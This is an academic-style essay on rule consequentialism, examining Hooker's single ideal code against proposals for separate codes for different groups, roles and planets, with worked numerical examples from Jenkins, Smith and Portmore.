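# Rule Consequentialism with Different Codes for Different Groups and Roles

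## What rule consequentialism says

Rule consequentialism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the moral code whose general adoption would have the best consequences. It is one of the consequentialist theories, which judge things by how much good they bring about. The best known of these, utilitarianism, takes the good to be well-being and gives everyone's well-being equal weight. The philosopher Brad Hooker, the leading modern defender of rule consequentialism, traces it back to George Berkeley in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). Berkeley wrote in 1712 that general rules should be chosen for the public good and that people should then act by following them. Hooker's own version has one code for all of humanity. Other philosophers think that different societies, professions or kinds of agent could each have their own, and whether they are right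 depends partly on details of the theory that at first seem merely technical.

### One promise, two verdicts

The main rival is act consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have better (expected) consequences. In *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross (1930) gave a case in which the two theories have different implications. You have promised A a favour that will do A 1,000 units of good. By breaking the promise you could do 1,001 units of good for B, to whom you have promised nothing, and the two acts have otherwise equally good effects. Under act consequentialism, you should break the promise. Ross thought that, on reflection, we don't believe this, though a much larger difference in good might justify breaking it.

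Ross considered the act consequentialist reply that the other effects are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's confidence in promises and breaking one weakens it. Call the first effect x and the second y. Keeping the promise then scores 1,000 + x and breaking it scores 1,001 − y, so keeping it is probably better. But if the favour to B is worth 1,000 + x + y + z, breaking the promise is better by z, however small z is. Ross also suspected that his opponents exaggerated how much a single breach affects general confidence. If two men are dying alone together and one has made the other a promise, nobody's future confidence is at stake, yet the duty to keep the promise seems to remain.

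Rule consequentialists reach Ross's verdict by a different route. They ask what would happen if people in general held one rule about promises rather than another. Suppose the rule were "keep your promises unless you can do slightly more good by breaking them". People would often talk themselves into thinking that the exception applied, everyone would know this, and a promise would be worth much less. A plainer rule does better, so the plainer rule goes into the code, and breaking the promise to A is wrong even though it would do one more unit of good. The two dying men fall under the same rule, since its value comes from people's holding it generally and doesn't depend on what it achieves in their case. (Ross would not have accepted this explanation. He thought that a promise creates a duty directly, whatever the usefulness of promising.)

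The rule about promises is not absolute either. Hooker's code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules to do it. That rule applies only when a great deal is at stake, so it does not permit breaking a promise to gain one extra unit. Hooker concedes that the theory may need a clearer definition of disaster.

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, points out that nearly all consequentialists want people to make everyday decisions by familiar rules, because people lack information, make mistakes, favour themselves, and could hardly trust one another if everyone calculated. Act and rule consequentialists disagree about what makes an act wrong. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, and you admit that you did because you follow a rule against lying. The boss is annoyed, and a lie would have gone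 undetected and done slightly more good. Act consequentialism recommends the rule you followed, but still counts your honest answer as wrong because lying would have had better consequences. Rule consequentialism counts the answer as right, because it uses the same rules to guide people and to judge what they do.

### Hooker's formula

Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) gave the theory its standard modern statement. In a 2002 review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Julia Driver called Hooker's version the best available form of rule consequentialism, though she doubted that it was better than a sophisticated act consequentialism. Roughly, Hooker's theory says that an act is wrong if and only if the ideal code forbids it, and that the ideal code is the one with the greatest expected value if "the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" internalizes it.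 Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and the calculation includes every cost of getting the code internalized. If two or more codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality is the ideal code.

The expected value of something is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In one of Hooker's examples, an act has a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3, so its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. The same method works in principle for a whole moral code, though Hooker admits that the estimates will often be impressionistic.

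Hooker judges codes by their expected value rather than the value they would actually turn out to have, because he wants to keep wrongness close to blameworthiness. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he imagines a society that relaxes its rules about sex so that consenting adults can have more pleasure. A terrible sexually transmitted disease, which nobody predicted, then spreads. The old rules would have had better results, but it would be ridiculous to blame people for failing to follow rules whose advantages they could not have known about. Rule consequentialists have not agreed on whose estimates should count: the agent's, the average person's, or the experts'.

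Giving priority to the worst off can change which code ranks higher. In Hooker's example, a small group has 10,000 people and a large group has 100,000. Under the first code, each member of the small group has 1 unit of well-being and each member of the large group has 10, for a total of 1,010,000. Under the second code, the figures are 8 and 9, for a total of 980,000. The first code therefore ranks higher if well-being is simply added up. If the well-being of the worse-off group counts double, the totals become 1,020,000 and 1,060,000, and the second code ranks higher. Hooker treats the choice between the two methods as unresolved, and a rule consequentialist can take either.

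Someone who has internalized a rule has made it part of their conscience. They want to follow it, feel guilty when they break it and blame others who do. Learning the rule is not enough, since a person can recite it without caring about it. Paulson (2024), in *Internalizing rules*, argues that descriptions like this one list the symptoms of internalization without explaining what connects them, and uses developmental psychology to explain the connection. On Paulson's account, the learner gradually takes over the teacher's role. A small child repeats an adult's instructions aloud and later begins to act on them. The speech then becomes internal, and eventually the rule shapes how the child sees a situation, so that the child no longer needs instructions.

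"Each new generation" means children who have not yet learned any morality. Hooker specifies such children so that old prejudices do not affect the choice of code. Suppose a code requires religious toleration, but the adults in a population were brought up to believe that one religion's members are superior and deserve the best jobs. Converting these adults would be far harder than teaching toleration to children. If that difficulty counted against the code, an unjustified belief would be protected just because it was entrenched. Hooker acknowledges that the children's teachers pose a problem. If they already hold the ideal code, it is unclear how they came by it. If they don't, their own beliefs will again make the code harder to teach. The phrase also excludes future generations whose natures have been changed by genetic engineering or some other breakthrough.

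"Everyone everywhere" is meant literally. In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, Hooker and Fletcher (2008) describe the test as imagining that the code takes hold among 90% of each socio-economic group in each society. This affects how demanding the code can be, because the burdens of a very demanding rule about helping others include those of instilling it in the poor as well as the rich. They also report that Hooker's book explicitly assumed that at least the basic moral rules are the same for everyone. The cost-benefit comparison therefore starts from a single code rather than producing one.

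When two codes look equally good, Hooker chooses the one closer to conventional morality. His reason is that social change regularly has unexpected effects, most of them apparently bad, and these become more likely the further a new code departs from the existing one. He still prefers a code with higher expected value to conventional morality, however strange that code looks.

### Compliance, acceptance and teaching

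Dale Miller's *Moral Education and Rule Consequentialism* (2020) distinguishes three things it could mean for a society to adopt a code: people generally obey it, accept it, or teach it.

Early rule consequentialists, among them John Austin in 1832 and Richard Brandt in 1959, framed the theory in terms of compliance with rules. But rules also affect people in ways other than through the acts they lead to. In *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching*, Timothy Miller (2020) repeats Hooker's example of a rule that endorses retaliation against attackers. If the rule deters every attack, nobody has to retaliate, so judging the rule only by acts of retaliation misses its whole benefit. Compliance can also hide a rule's bad effects. Perhaps the only way to get everyone to obey the rule "maximize the good" on every occasion is to make them care no more for their friends and children than for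 strangers, which would also leave them fairly apathetic about everything.

For reasons like these, most rule consequentialists moved to acceptance, which in Hooker's version means internalization. Acceptance brings in the internalization cost, which is what it takes to teach a code and get people to internalize it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding, and its expected value once people have accepted it is n. Code B is more complicated and demanding, and its expected value once accepted is n + 5. But the internalization cost is 1 for A and 7 for B, so A has the higher net value, n − 1 against n − 2.

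| | Value once accepted | Cost of instilling it | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | n | 1 | n − 1 |
| Code B | n + 5 | 7 | n − 2 |

Code A scores one unit higher than Code B. The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the burden of instilling B had been less than 6 units, B would have scored higher. The example shows that the code under which people would live best may still not be the ideal code, because instilling it is too great a burden. The burdens include time, effort and what Hooker and Fletcher call "psychological turmoil". They recur because each generation of infants starts out about as selfish as the last.

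Because of this subtraction, Hooker expects the ideal code to have a limited number of rules, with few exceptions and a ceiling on the sacrifices they require. The subtraction is also a large part of the answer to the collapse objection, which holds that rule consequentialism ends up requiring exactly the same acts as act consequentialism.

Hooker assumes that people have accepted a code, estimates the value of that, and then separately subtracts the burden of getting them to accept it. More recently, Tim Mulgan, Timothy Miller and Dale Miller think that acceptance is the wrong place to start. They ask instead what we should expect if people taught the code to everyone except those with serious cognitive or motivational deficits. Some pupils would learn it well. Others would garble it, or learn it and lack the will to follow it, and a few would end up with no moral motivation at all. The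 calculation includes all of these results. Hooker grants that this approach has definite advantages, including its fit with the idea that a moral code should be public knowledge.

Paulson takes the same side on psychological grounds: if internalizing a rule consists in taking over one's own instruction, then teaching is simply the start of internalizing. That makes the two hard to pull apart, but it doesn't tell us from which point to count the consequences. A better reason for preferring the teaching version, to my mind's-eye view of a society choosing a code, would be that

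 a society can decide what to teach but cannot decide how many of its members will take the lesson in.

### Why 90%

Anyone who keeps the acceptance version has to say how many people accept the code in the imagined world. Hooker imagines a society in which some people reject the code, so that it has to include rules for dealing with them. On his theory, those people are still morally mistaken. If everyone instead fully accepted and obeyed rules against assault, theft and lying, there would be little or no need to punish anybody. Teaching a rule about punishment would still take effort, so the ideal code would leave it out. It would also have no rules for dealing with amoralists, so it would be of little use in a world with criminals.

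The figure of 90%, which Brandt had sometimes mentioned, is a compromise. Hooker wanted a number close enough to 100% to preserve the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, but low enough to make the problems of partial compliance visible. Hooker and Fletcher concede that these considerations do not require choosing 90%. They think the arbitrariness does little harm so long as the resulting rules have no implausible implications.

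Michael Ridge thinks it does more harm than that, and proposes to rank codes by their average expected utility across all levels of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher answer with a case simplified to three levels. Code A is worth 100 whether 100%, 50% or 1% of people accept it. Code B is worth 323 at 100% acceptance and −10 at the other two levels. The averages are 100 and 101, so Ridge's test selects B, even though B is worse than A unless everyone accepts it, which may never happen in any society. This is a fair objection to simple averaging. But Hooker's test has a similar weakness, since a code that did very well at 90% acceptance and terribly at 70% would pass it.

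Holly Smith pointed out that fixing the figure at 90% also leaves open what the other 10% believe. If their codes conflict sharply with the majority's, the majority will need more rules about enforcement and settling disputes than if the codes are similar and the two groups seldom clash, so a different code might come out best. The teaching version doesn't stipulate a percentage, but it still requires a forecast of how the teaching will turn out.

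### Whose good, and whose code

All these versions count the good of everyone whom a code affects, but that leaves open whether all those people must share the code. Hooker describes act consequentialism as "individualist" about decision procedures, because it prescribes to each person whatever procedure would be best for that person to internalize. Rule consequentialism is "collectivist", because it tests a procedure by what would happen if everyone internalized it. Hooker's own theory is collectivist in this sense, but a theory can count everyone's good without being so. Timothy Miller notes that the uniformity in Dale Miller's version holds only within whatever group the teaching is for. A code for surgeons alone could face the same impartial test as a code for humanity, with every patient's well-being counted.

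## One code with conditions or several codes

On the universal view, one ideal code applies to everyone. On the relative view, different groups or individuals may have different ideal codes. Leonard Kahn, who calls the universal view Absolute Rule Consequentialism, distinguished three versions of the relative view in 2012. Ryan Jenkins (2014), in *On Good People*, quotes all three:

- **Weak thesis:** each relevant group has its own ideal code. A group must have at least two members and must leave somebody out.
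- **Moderate thesis:** some ideal codes hold for groups, and others hold for a single person.
- **Strong thesis:** each person has exactly one ideal code.

Kahn accepts the moderate thesis. Read literally, the strong thesis is compatible with the universal view, because if everyone has the same code, each person has exactly one. Jenkins removes the ambiguity by defining a person's code as the one whose internalization by that person would have the best consequences, which makes the strong thesis the same as individual rule consequentialism. The weak thesis is incomplete without an account of which groups are "relevant". By Kahn's definition, ten people form 1,012 different groups, each person belongs to 510 of them, and nobody thinks that all of these need codes.

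Jenkins's own formulation starts from a complete assignment of codes to people, called an arrangement. It has three clauses:

1. An act is wrong for you if it breaks the code you are subject to.
2. You are subject to a code if and only if this fits the ideal arrangement of codes.
3. The ideal arrangement is the one with the greatest expected well-being.

The third clause ranks whole arrangements rather than single codes, and it doesn't require the codes to differ. If giving everyone the same code would have the best expected results, that is the ideal arrangement. Unlike Hooker's formulation, Jenkins's uses the same comparison of expected results to settle both the number of codes and their content. Jenkins admits that the formulation is only a sketch. A full version would have to specify how to divide people among codes, and Jenkins mentions intellectual capacity, natural altruism, nationality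 and social group as possible criteria.

### Other things called relative

In *Relativism*, Shelly Kagan takes the most common version of moral relativism to be a different view, on which you ought to follow your society's moral code. On this view, a code belongs to a society because enough of its members accept it. It seems to follow that a society cannot have the wrong moral code. If a society's code permits slavery, a reformer who calls slavery wrong would be mistaken until enough people had changed their minds.

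On the relative view in rule consequentialism, a reformer who opposes slavery in a slaveholding society can be right from the start. That society's ideal code is the one that would do the most good, counting the slaves' well-being like anyone else's, and a code that permits slavery is very unlikely to meet that standard.

Kagan reserves the word "relativism" for differences in the most basic moral principles, so by that standard the relative view isn't relativism. Someone who has made a promise has a duty that other people lack, and societies divide up moral labour in different ways, but a single principle can lie behind all these duties. Similarly, someone short of calcium should eat plenty of dairy products and a lactose-intolerant person should avoid them, and both pieces of advice are objectively correct. Relative rule consequentialists likewise derive their different codes from one basic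 principle about the best arrangement. Jenkins nevertheless calls the position a form of moral relativism, because the same act at the same time can be right for one person and wrong for another, though the choice of label matters little.

A code also doesn't become relative just because its rules mention the agent. Philosophers call a rule like "Pay special attention to the needs of your own family" agent-relative because it directs different parents to different children. But everyone learns the same rule, so Hooker can include it in a code for all of humanity.

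A group's code is judged by its effects on everyone, not only on the group's members. Suppose that a rule against criticizing colleagues in public would benefit doctors but harm patients more. Under Jenkins's third clause, the patients' losses count, so the doctors' code would not include the rule. The strong thesis is also impartial, since the best code for you to internalize is the one that is best for everybody your conduct affects. Jenkins credits Kahn with showing that this does not amount to egoism.

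### Rewriting several codes as one

The whole dispute can look merely verbal, because any set of codes can be written as one long code: "If you are in group 1, follow code 1; if you are in group 2, follow code 2", and so on. The long code forbids each person exactly what the separate codes forbade. Everyone shares its conditional rules, but each rule binds only those who meet its condition. Universalists do not reject such rules. Holly Smith observes in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* that Hooker seems to have no problem with conditions such as how intelligent the agent is or whether the agent is a parent.

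A single code with conditions can also be translated into several codes. Jenkins describes a world in which everyone learns the rule "if you are at least moderately well off, give a tenth of your income to charity". In another world, the better off learn the unconditional rule "give a tenth of your income to charity", and the poor learn no rule about charity. Jenkins stipulates that people's behavior and well-being are the same in both worlds.

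Separate codes may already contain an unstated condition about group membership. Suppose one group's code permits white lies and another's forbids them. If both codes apply to everyone, at least one is mistaken. Kagan expects most relativists to say that each code tacitly applies only to members of its own group, in which case the two don't conflict. A rule consequentialist who defends separate codes can say the same.

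If a code were only a list of forbidden acts, the choice between one conditional code and several separate codes would not matter. Under compliance versions of rule consequentialism, both options must score the same, because people who obey either do the same things. Under versions that count internalization, the scores can differ, because they also depend on which rules each person has to internalize.

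Under a single conditional code, everyone internalizes every rule, including rules that will never apply to them. Learning them all can take a lot of effort. Hooker and Fletcher imagine a code with one set of instructions for when 100% of people accept good rules, another for 99%, another for 98%, and so on. People who followed it would probably do better at most levels of acceptance than people with a simpler code, but it would be very hard to learn. A code with a clause for every occupation would have the same problem.

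Separate codes avoid that drawback, but somebody has to sort the learners into groups. Jenkins imagines a kindergarten teacher who divides the class by income and asks half the children to cover their ears whenever morality comes up. The condition remains, but the teacher rather than the pupils applies it.

Separate codes also change what people can expect of one another and whom they blame. A patient who has internalized the rule that doctors keep secrets will resent a doctor who gossips, but a patient who has never heard of the rule may not know what to expect from doctors and may not resent the gossip.

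Jenkins credits Jussi Suikkanen with a related objection, that it is unclear which code governs dealings between people with different codes. Under Jenkins's first clause, each person's own code determines whether that person acts wrongly, but this formal answer is not much help in practice. Suppose a doctor's code permits withholding a frightening diagnosis and the patient's code counts that as lying. The patient will sincerely accuse a doctor who has done nothing wrong. A good arrangement would need rules about how to treat people who have other codes. Everyone concerned would have to learn those rules too, which would offset some of the learning that separate codes avoid.

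The choice between one code and several also matters for people who move between groups. Someone who becomes rich already has the right rule if they internalized the conditional rule about charity, but they would need a second moral education as an adult if they were brought up on the code for the poor. Jenkins sets social mobility aside when introducing the two worlds and returns to it as an objection. Kagan raises a similar question about travellers, who might either keep the code of their own society or adopt the code of the place they are visiting.

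A code for a group or role also needs to specify which duties continue after someone leaves. If doctors could escape the duty of confidentiality by resigning, the rule would not protect patients for long. Conditional rules need careful wording for the same reason. A retired doctor could reveal patients' secrets under "If you are a doctor, keep your patients' secrets," but not under "Keep the secrets you learned as a doctor."

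### Ninety citizens and ten doctors

Invented figures show how these differences could decide the matter. A town has ninety citizens and ten doctors, and getting one person to internalize the rule that doctors keep patients' secrets reduces well-being by 1 unit. Teaching everyone the rule reduces well-being by 100 units. Teaching only the doctors reduces it by 10, plus 5 for teaching them separately, plus a loss L because patients don't know the rule and some will, for instance, hide embarrassing symptoms. If the doctors keep secrets equally well in either case, separate codes are better only if 15 + L is less than 100, so L must be below 85.

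The threshold of 85 is the 90 units saved by not teaching the citizens the rule, minus the 5 spent on separate teaching. That is about 0.94 per citizen, so separate codes are better unless not knowing the rule harms the average citizen almost as much as learning it would. The number of doctors doesn't affect the threshold, because they have to learn the rule either way.

The apparently strong result for separate codes depends heavily on the assumed teaching burden of 1 unit per person. Most people learn a general rule about keeping confidences anyway, and extending it to doctors might take only 0.05 units per person. Teaching the citizens would then take 4.5 units, less than the 5 for separate teaching, and the shared code would be better even if L were zero.

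An intermediate option is for patients to know that doctors keep secrets without internalizing the rule themselves. Suppose that telling each citizen this costs 0.2, or 18 in total, and reduces the loss from L to a smaller amount M.

| Who learns what | Total cost | If L = 60 and M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone internalizes the rule | 100 | 100 |
| Doctors internalize it, citizens don't know of it | 15 + L | 75 |
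| Doctors internalize it, citizens hear about it | 33 + M | 43 |

With these figures, the best arrangement is to give the doctors a separate code and tell everyone what is in it. Publishing the code is worthwhile whenever it removes more than 18 units of loss. Under the shared code, ninety more people would be disposed to blame a doctor who revealed a secret, an advantage the comparison leaves out. If that made doctors more careful, the assumption that they keep secrets equally well in every case would be wrong.

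People become doctors as adults, so the separate teaching has to come after childhood. This fits awkwardly with a test in which we imagine teaching a code to a new generation of children. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recommends judging codes by the rules people have at the end of their moral development, rather than by the simpler ones they learn when very young, and for doctors that development could reasonably extend through medical school.

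### Choosing the codes together

The doctors example changes one rule and holds everything else fixed. In general, a rule consequentialist can't choose group codes one at a time, because the effects of one group's code depend on what the other groups do.

Smith's case of three factories on a river can illustrate this, though Smith designed it to make a different point. Each owner can discharge waste into the river or burn it, and burning is more expensive. The river stays healthy if at most one owner discharges waste, but it is severely polluted if two or three do.

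Suppose all three owners currently discharge, and we look for the best rule for each in turn while the other two keep discharging. The best rule is "discharge" every time, since burning would cost that owner money without saving the river. Yet if two owners had the rule "burn" and the third had the rule "discharge", the river would be healthy and one owner would be spared the expense. We find this solution only by comparing whole arrangements, as Jenkins's third clause requires. Individual rule consequentialism could miss it because it selects each person's best code separately.

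Smith's own target is a shared code whose rules depend on what other people are doing. Such a code could require each of the three owners to discharge if both of the others are discharging, burn if exactly one of them is, and discharge if neither is. The owners can all obey this code while all of them pollute, or while two burn and one discharges. The question of what would happen if everyone accepted the code therefore has no definite answer, and Smith thinks this is fatal for versions of rule consequentialism that rely on such rules.

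Assigning roles to the owners solves the problem in this case, but a single code can do that too, with a rule such as "the factory furthest upstream may discharge and the others must burn". The reference to other people's conduct makes the outcome indeterminate, and a condition about who you are, such as being a doctor, doesn't have that effect.

Comparing arrangements takes much more work than comparing codes. Five candidate codes give five options to assess for a single population but 125 for three groups, and only five of those 125 give everyone the same code. Hooker and Fletcher object that Ridge's proposal to average over all levels of acceptance asks too much, since comparing just three codes would require more than 300 calculations. Their objection also counts against comparing arrangements. A defender of several codes can answer that many groups hardly affect one another, so their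 codes can be considered separately. That is plausible for beekeepers and airline pilots, but not for doctors and patients, who affect one another directly.

Even the choice of a single code depends in this way on the people who reject it, as an example from Smith shows. Two people face the same choice, but only one accepts the code. Code X requires an act worth 100. Code Y requires an act worth 90, which is also what a selfish person would do. The rejecter loses 5 through guilt, plus another 25 through social disapproval if the act visibly breaks the code. If the rejecter is selfish, Y scores higher, with 90 + 90 − 5 = 175 against 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 for X. If the rejecter instead follows the prevailing morality, which requires an act worth only 10, X scores higher, with 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 against 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 for Y.

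| | Rejecter is selfish | Rejecter follows the prevailing morality |
|---|---|---|
| Code X | 160 | 80 |
| Code Y | 175 | 70 |

The ranking of the codes therefore depends on what the rejecter does. Smith sees no principled way to stipulate this and concludes that rule consequentialism faces a serious problem unless someone finds one.

The reversal is harder to produce at Hooker's 90% acceptance. With nine accepters, one rejecter and otherwise the same figures, X beats Y by 960 to 895 if the rejecter is selfish and by 880 to 790 if the rejecter follows the prevailing morality. The scores still depend on what the rejecter is like, but a tenth of the population can usually change which code wins only if their conduct makes an unusually large difference.

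Doctors are such people, and they make up a tenth of the imaginary town. A shared code could reach 90% acceptance if every doctor rejected it and everyone else accepted it, but the rule about secrets would achieve nothing. Hooker and Fletcher's requirement that 90% of each socio-economic group accept the code might not prevent this, because in a larger society the doctors could all be among the tenth of the professional class who reject it. So even a universalist needs to know which people accept the code as well as how many.

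An arrangement of codes answers part of Smith's question because it specifies what the other groups learn. When we assess the citizens' code, for example, we know which code the doctors were taught. But each group will still have rejecters, perhaps one doctor and nine citizens, and the results will depend on how they behave towards everyone else. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, treats partial acceptance as one instance of the broader problem that selecting an ideal code requires assumptions about who will accept and comply with the rules and about how people will teach and enforce them. Someone who proposes several codes has to make these assumptions separately for each group, and then make further ones about how the groups will treat each other.

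## The case for several codes and the appeal to a shared morality

Comparing whole arrangements of codes takes a lot of work, so a defender of several codes has to show that they could do some good that a single code couldn't. Leonard Kahn's 2012 argument appeals to costless benefits, which make some people better off and nobody worse off. If giving one group its own code would produce such a benefit, a theory that allows only one code has to pass it up, which seems perverse. According to Jenkins, Kahn gives two examples, one with populations in different possible worlds and one with populations in the same world that cannot affect each other.

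Kahn assesses the universal and relative views by reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous. You compare general theories with your firmest moral convictions and prefer the one that best explains and supports them. Hooker argues for rule consequentialism in the same way, so Kahn is challenging him with a test he endorses. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker finds weaknesses in a more direct argument, which starts from the premise that the goal of morality is to produce the best consequences. One weakness is that many people don't accept this premise.

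Hooker even relies on a conviction much like Kahn's when he argues against satisficing act consequentialism, which permits any act whose results are good enough. In an example adapted from Tim Mulgan, you can press a button that saves fifty people from terrible pain, press another that saves forty-nine, or do nothing, and none of these requires any sacrifice from you. The satisficing theory presumably permits you to save only forty-nine. Hooker thinks most of us are confident this would be wrong, and he considers the example devastating to the theory.

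The two cases differ, though, because the person at the buttons can help the fiftieth victim, whereas a moral theory doesn't help anybody merely by being true. If the relative view were correct but nobody taught the separate codes, nobody would be better off. Hooker makes a similar complaint about the direct argument, that the theory it would be best for people to accept may not be the correct one. Kahn's argument must therefore also assume that the best codes to instil are the ones that determine right and wrong. Rule consequentialists already believe something close to that, so the argument has some force against Hooker, even if it has little against anyone else.

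### Jenkins's four worlds

Jenkins develops the appeal to costless benefits by comparing four worlds that differ in what people learn about charity. Worlds 2 and 3 are the pair described earlier.

| | What the better off learn | What the poor learn |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Give a tenth of your income | Give a tenth of your income |
| World 2 | If you are at least moderately well off, give a tenth | If you are at least moderately well off, give a tenth |
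| World 3 | Give a tenth of your income | Nothing about charity |
| World 4 | Give a tenth of your income | A useful rule about something else |

The argument runs:

1. World 2 is better than World 1.
2. World 3 is no worse than World 2.
3. World 4 is better than World 3.
4. So World 4 is better than World 1.

The first premise is easy to accept. In World 1 the poor give money to charities for the worst off, and doing so may leave the givers worse off. Jenkins argues that even if the charities gave the money back to them, it would arrive weeks or months later, leaving them short in the meantime, and overheads would use up some of it.

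But Hooker accepts World 2, and Jenkins notes that Hooker himself proposes the conditional rule. A universalist has to resist the claim that World 4 is better than World 2, which follows from the second and third premises alone. The first premise leads readers to agree that rich and poor should act differently, which may make teaching them differently seem a small step.

Jenkins stipulates that people do equally well in Worlds 2 and 3, which seems to secure the second premise. But Jenkins also says that people have less to learn in World 3. The poor have one fewer rule, and the better off learn a rule without a condition attached. This should make World 3 slightly better than World 2, unless something else offsets it.

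Jenkins expects no objections to the third premise. The idea is that the poor in World 3 have unused capacity to learn rules, and that one more rule would almost always do some good. This depends on how the burden of learning grows with the number of rules. Suppose a new rule would do 6 units of good for each person who learned it. If every rule took 5 units to instil, however many others a person knew, the new rule would already be in the ideal single code, and dropping the charity rule for the poor would not change that.

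Now suppose a person's tenth rule takes 5 units of effort to instil and the eleventh takes 7. In World 2 the charity rule is the tenth, so adding the new rule would lose 1 unit per person. In World 4 the new rule is the tenth for the poor, and it does 6 units of good for 5 units of effort. Jenkins needs a case like this, and it is plausible because, as Hooker notes, people can't keep too many rules straight.

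With these figures, World 4 is better than World 2 by 6 units for each poor person. Both worlds lose 5 units by teaching that person a tenth rule, but the rule benefits the person's neighbours only in World 4. World 3 gains 5 of those 6 units just by not teaching the poor a rule they can't use, so the extra rule in World 4 adds only 1 unit. Most of the case for separate codes therefore depends on the second premise, and the objections to that premise matter a great deal.

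The new rule might also leave some people worse off. Jenkins suggests that it might concern how to treat other people or their property. If only the poor learned a stricter rule about property, they would bear the restraint and the guilt, while the rich, who own most of the property, would get much of the protection. The total good might increase, but the poor would lose overall unless they gained at least as much as they gave up.

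### Groups that have to live together

Hooker mentions convenience as an advantage of one code for everyone. He doesn't elaborate, but Jenkins takes him to mean that teaching different codes to different groups is harder. Two further objections to separate codes are that they would reinforce a caste system, which would make people unhappy once they were aware of it, and that people who moved between classes would have the wrong code.

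Social mobility can easily cancel the gain. Suppose that World 4 produces the 6 extra units per poor person, and that giving a newly rich adult a second moral education uses up 60 units. Separate codes then lose their advantage if one in ten of the poor becomes rich, even without counting the rich who become poor. Skipping the second education would avoid this loss, but some of the newly rich would then never give to charity.

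Jussi Suikkanen's worry about people with different codes raises a deeper problem than disputes over particular acts. Part of the appeal of rule consequentialism is that it offers an impartial justification for moral rules. If two people have internalized different rules, neither can justify an act to the other by pointing to a rule they both accept. They might still agree on the principle behind having different rules. A rich person could tell a poor one, "We have different rules because this division is best for everyone, counting you as much as me." This justification is impartial, but it works only if the poor person knows about the division and believes it is best.

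Jenkins answers all of these objections with a single thought experiment. Two planets are so far apart that their inhabitants cannot affect each other. Both populations have the same capacities for reason and empathy as humans, but one planet is desperately short of resources. Each population learns the code that is best in its own circumstances, including its own rule about sharing. No teacher has to divide a class, nobody resents a caste system, nobody moves between the planets, and nobody has to justify anything to a person with the other code. Jenkins concludes that people alive at the same time can be subject to different codes, but admits that this doesn't establish the same for social groups in a world like ours.

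That admission concedes most of what is in dispute. The planets example removes every drawback of separate codes by removing all contact between the groups, so it can't show whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks where there is contact. Jenkins's original example, charity from the rich to the poor, also requires contact. The planets example does give us a reason to doubt that a single code is required in principle, because if separate codes would be better for both planets, a rule consequentialist needs some further reason to insist on a single one.

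Even here, the gain from separate codes may be small. A single code could include the rule "if resources are desperately scarce, hold them in common", and people on both planets would do the right things. Separate codes would only spare people on the richer planet from learning a rule they didn't need.

Jenkins has a better reply for groups that interact, though it appears in a discussion of generations. If contact between people with different codes makes things worse, we can include those effects when we decide which codes to teach. Separate codes must then do enough good to outweigh the problems raised as objections: extra teaching, resentment, re-education and disputes. There is little reason to expect this for rich and poor people in one society, who deal with each other daily and sometimes move from one group to the other.

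### Portmore's planet

Douglas Portmore (2009), in *Rule-Consequentialism and Irrelevant Others*, describes another case that can be a problem for the universal view. He imagines an inhabited planet, Zargon, that has ten times as many people as Earth and is too far away for anyone on Earth to affect. The Zargonians long ago developed microchips that instil a moral code in the brain at a tenth of the usual burden per person. The chips work with only two codes, M and the more demanding E. An oracle tells people on Earth what would happen if the Zargonians internalized each code.

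Portmore's totals imply the following figures, in which the first number is the good a code does and the second is the burden of instilling it:

| | Earth | Zargon | Both planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code M | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 | 20,000 − 500 = 19,500 | 21,000 |
| Code E | 19,000 − 18,000 = 1,000 | 190,000 − 18,000 = 172,000 | 173,000 |

If Earth were alone, Code M would be the ideal code. Once Zargon is included, Code E is better by a wide margin, and people on Earth have to make much greater sacrifices for the needy. Nothing on Earth has changed, and the Zargonians neither gain nor lose from what happens there. Portmore finds it implausible that our duties to the poor could depend on the Zargonians.

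The case is a problem for Hooker's version in particular, because he tests a code by supposing that "everyone everywhere" internalizes it. Portmore rules out two ways of excluding the Zargonians. They could be human colonists, so limiting the code to humans wouldn't exclude them, and their technology is old, so Hooker's later exception for new developments of this kind doesn't apply. Portmore also rejects the idea of a separate code for each species. If two species lived together in one moral community, their inability to interbreed would be no reason to give them different codes.

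The relative view does well in this case because giving Code M to Earth and Code E to Zargon produces 1,500 + 172,000 = 173,500 units, 500 more than giving Code E to both. Earth gets all of the extra 500 units and nobody on Zargon loses anything, so this is a much clearer example of a benefit without a loss than World 4, at least for Earth taken as a whole. The case weakens the universal view and, as far as it goes, supports Kahn and Jenkins.

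A universalist could propose a conditional code on which people follow E if their society can easily instil it, and M otherwise. Portmore blocks this by stipulating that no other codes work on the chips. In a more realistic case, the conditional code might do nearly as well as two separate ones. But the universalist would then have to let duties vary with how easily people can learn them, which is a large concession even if everyone formally shares the code.

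The example of a second planet, Egon, shows that the problem can arise without a huge number of needy strangers. Nobody on Egon needs help, so the amount of aid there is the same whether its inhabitants internalize Code M or a less demanding Code N. Suppose that the two codes are equally hard to instil on Earth, where M does more good, but that M would be extremely hard to instil on Egon. N could then be the ideal code for both planets, and needy people on Earth would lose their claim to help because of the psychology of people on Egon.

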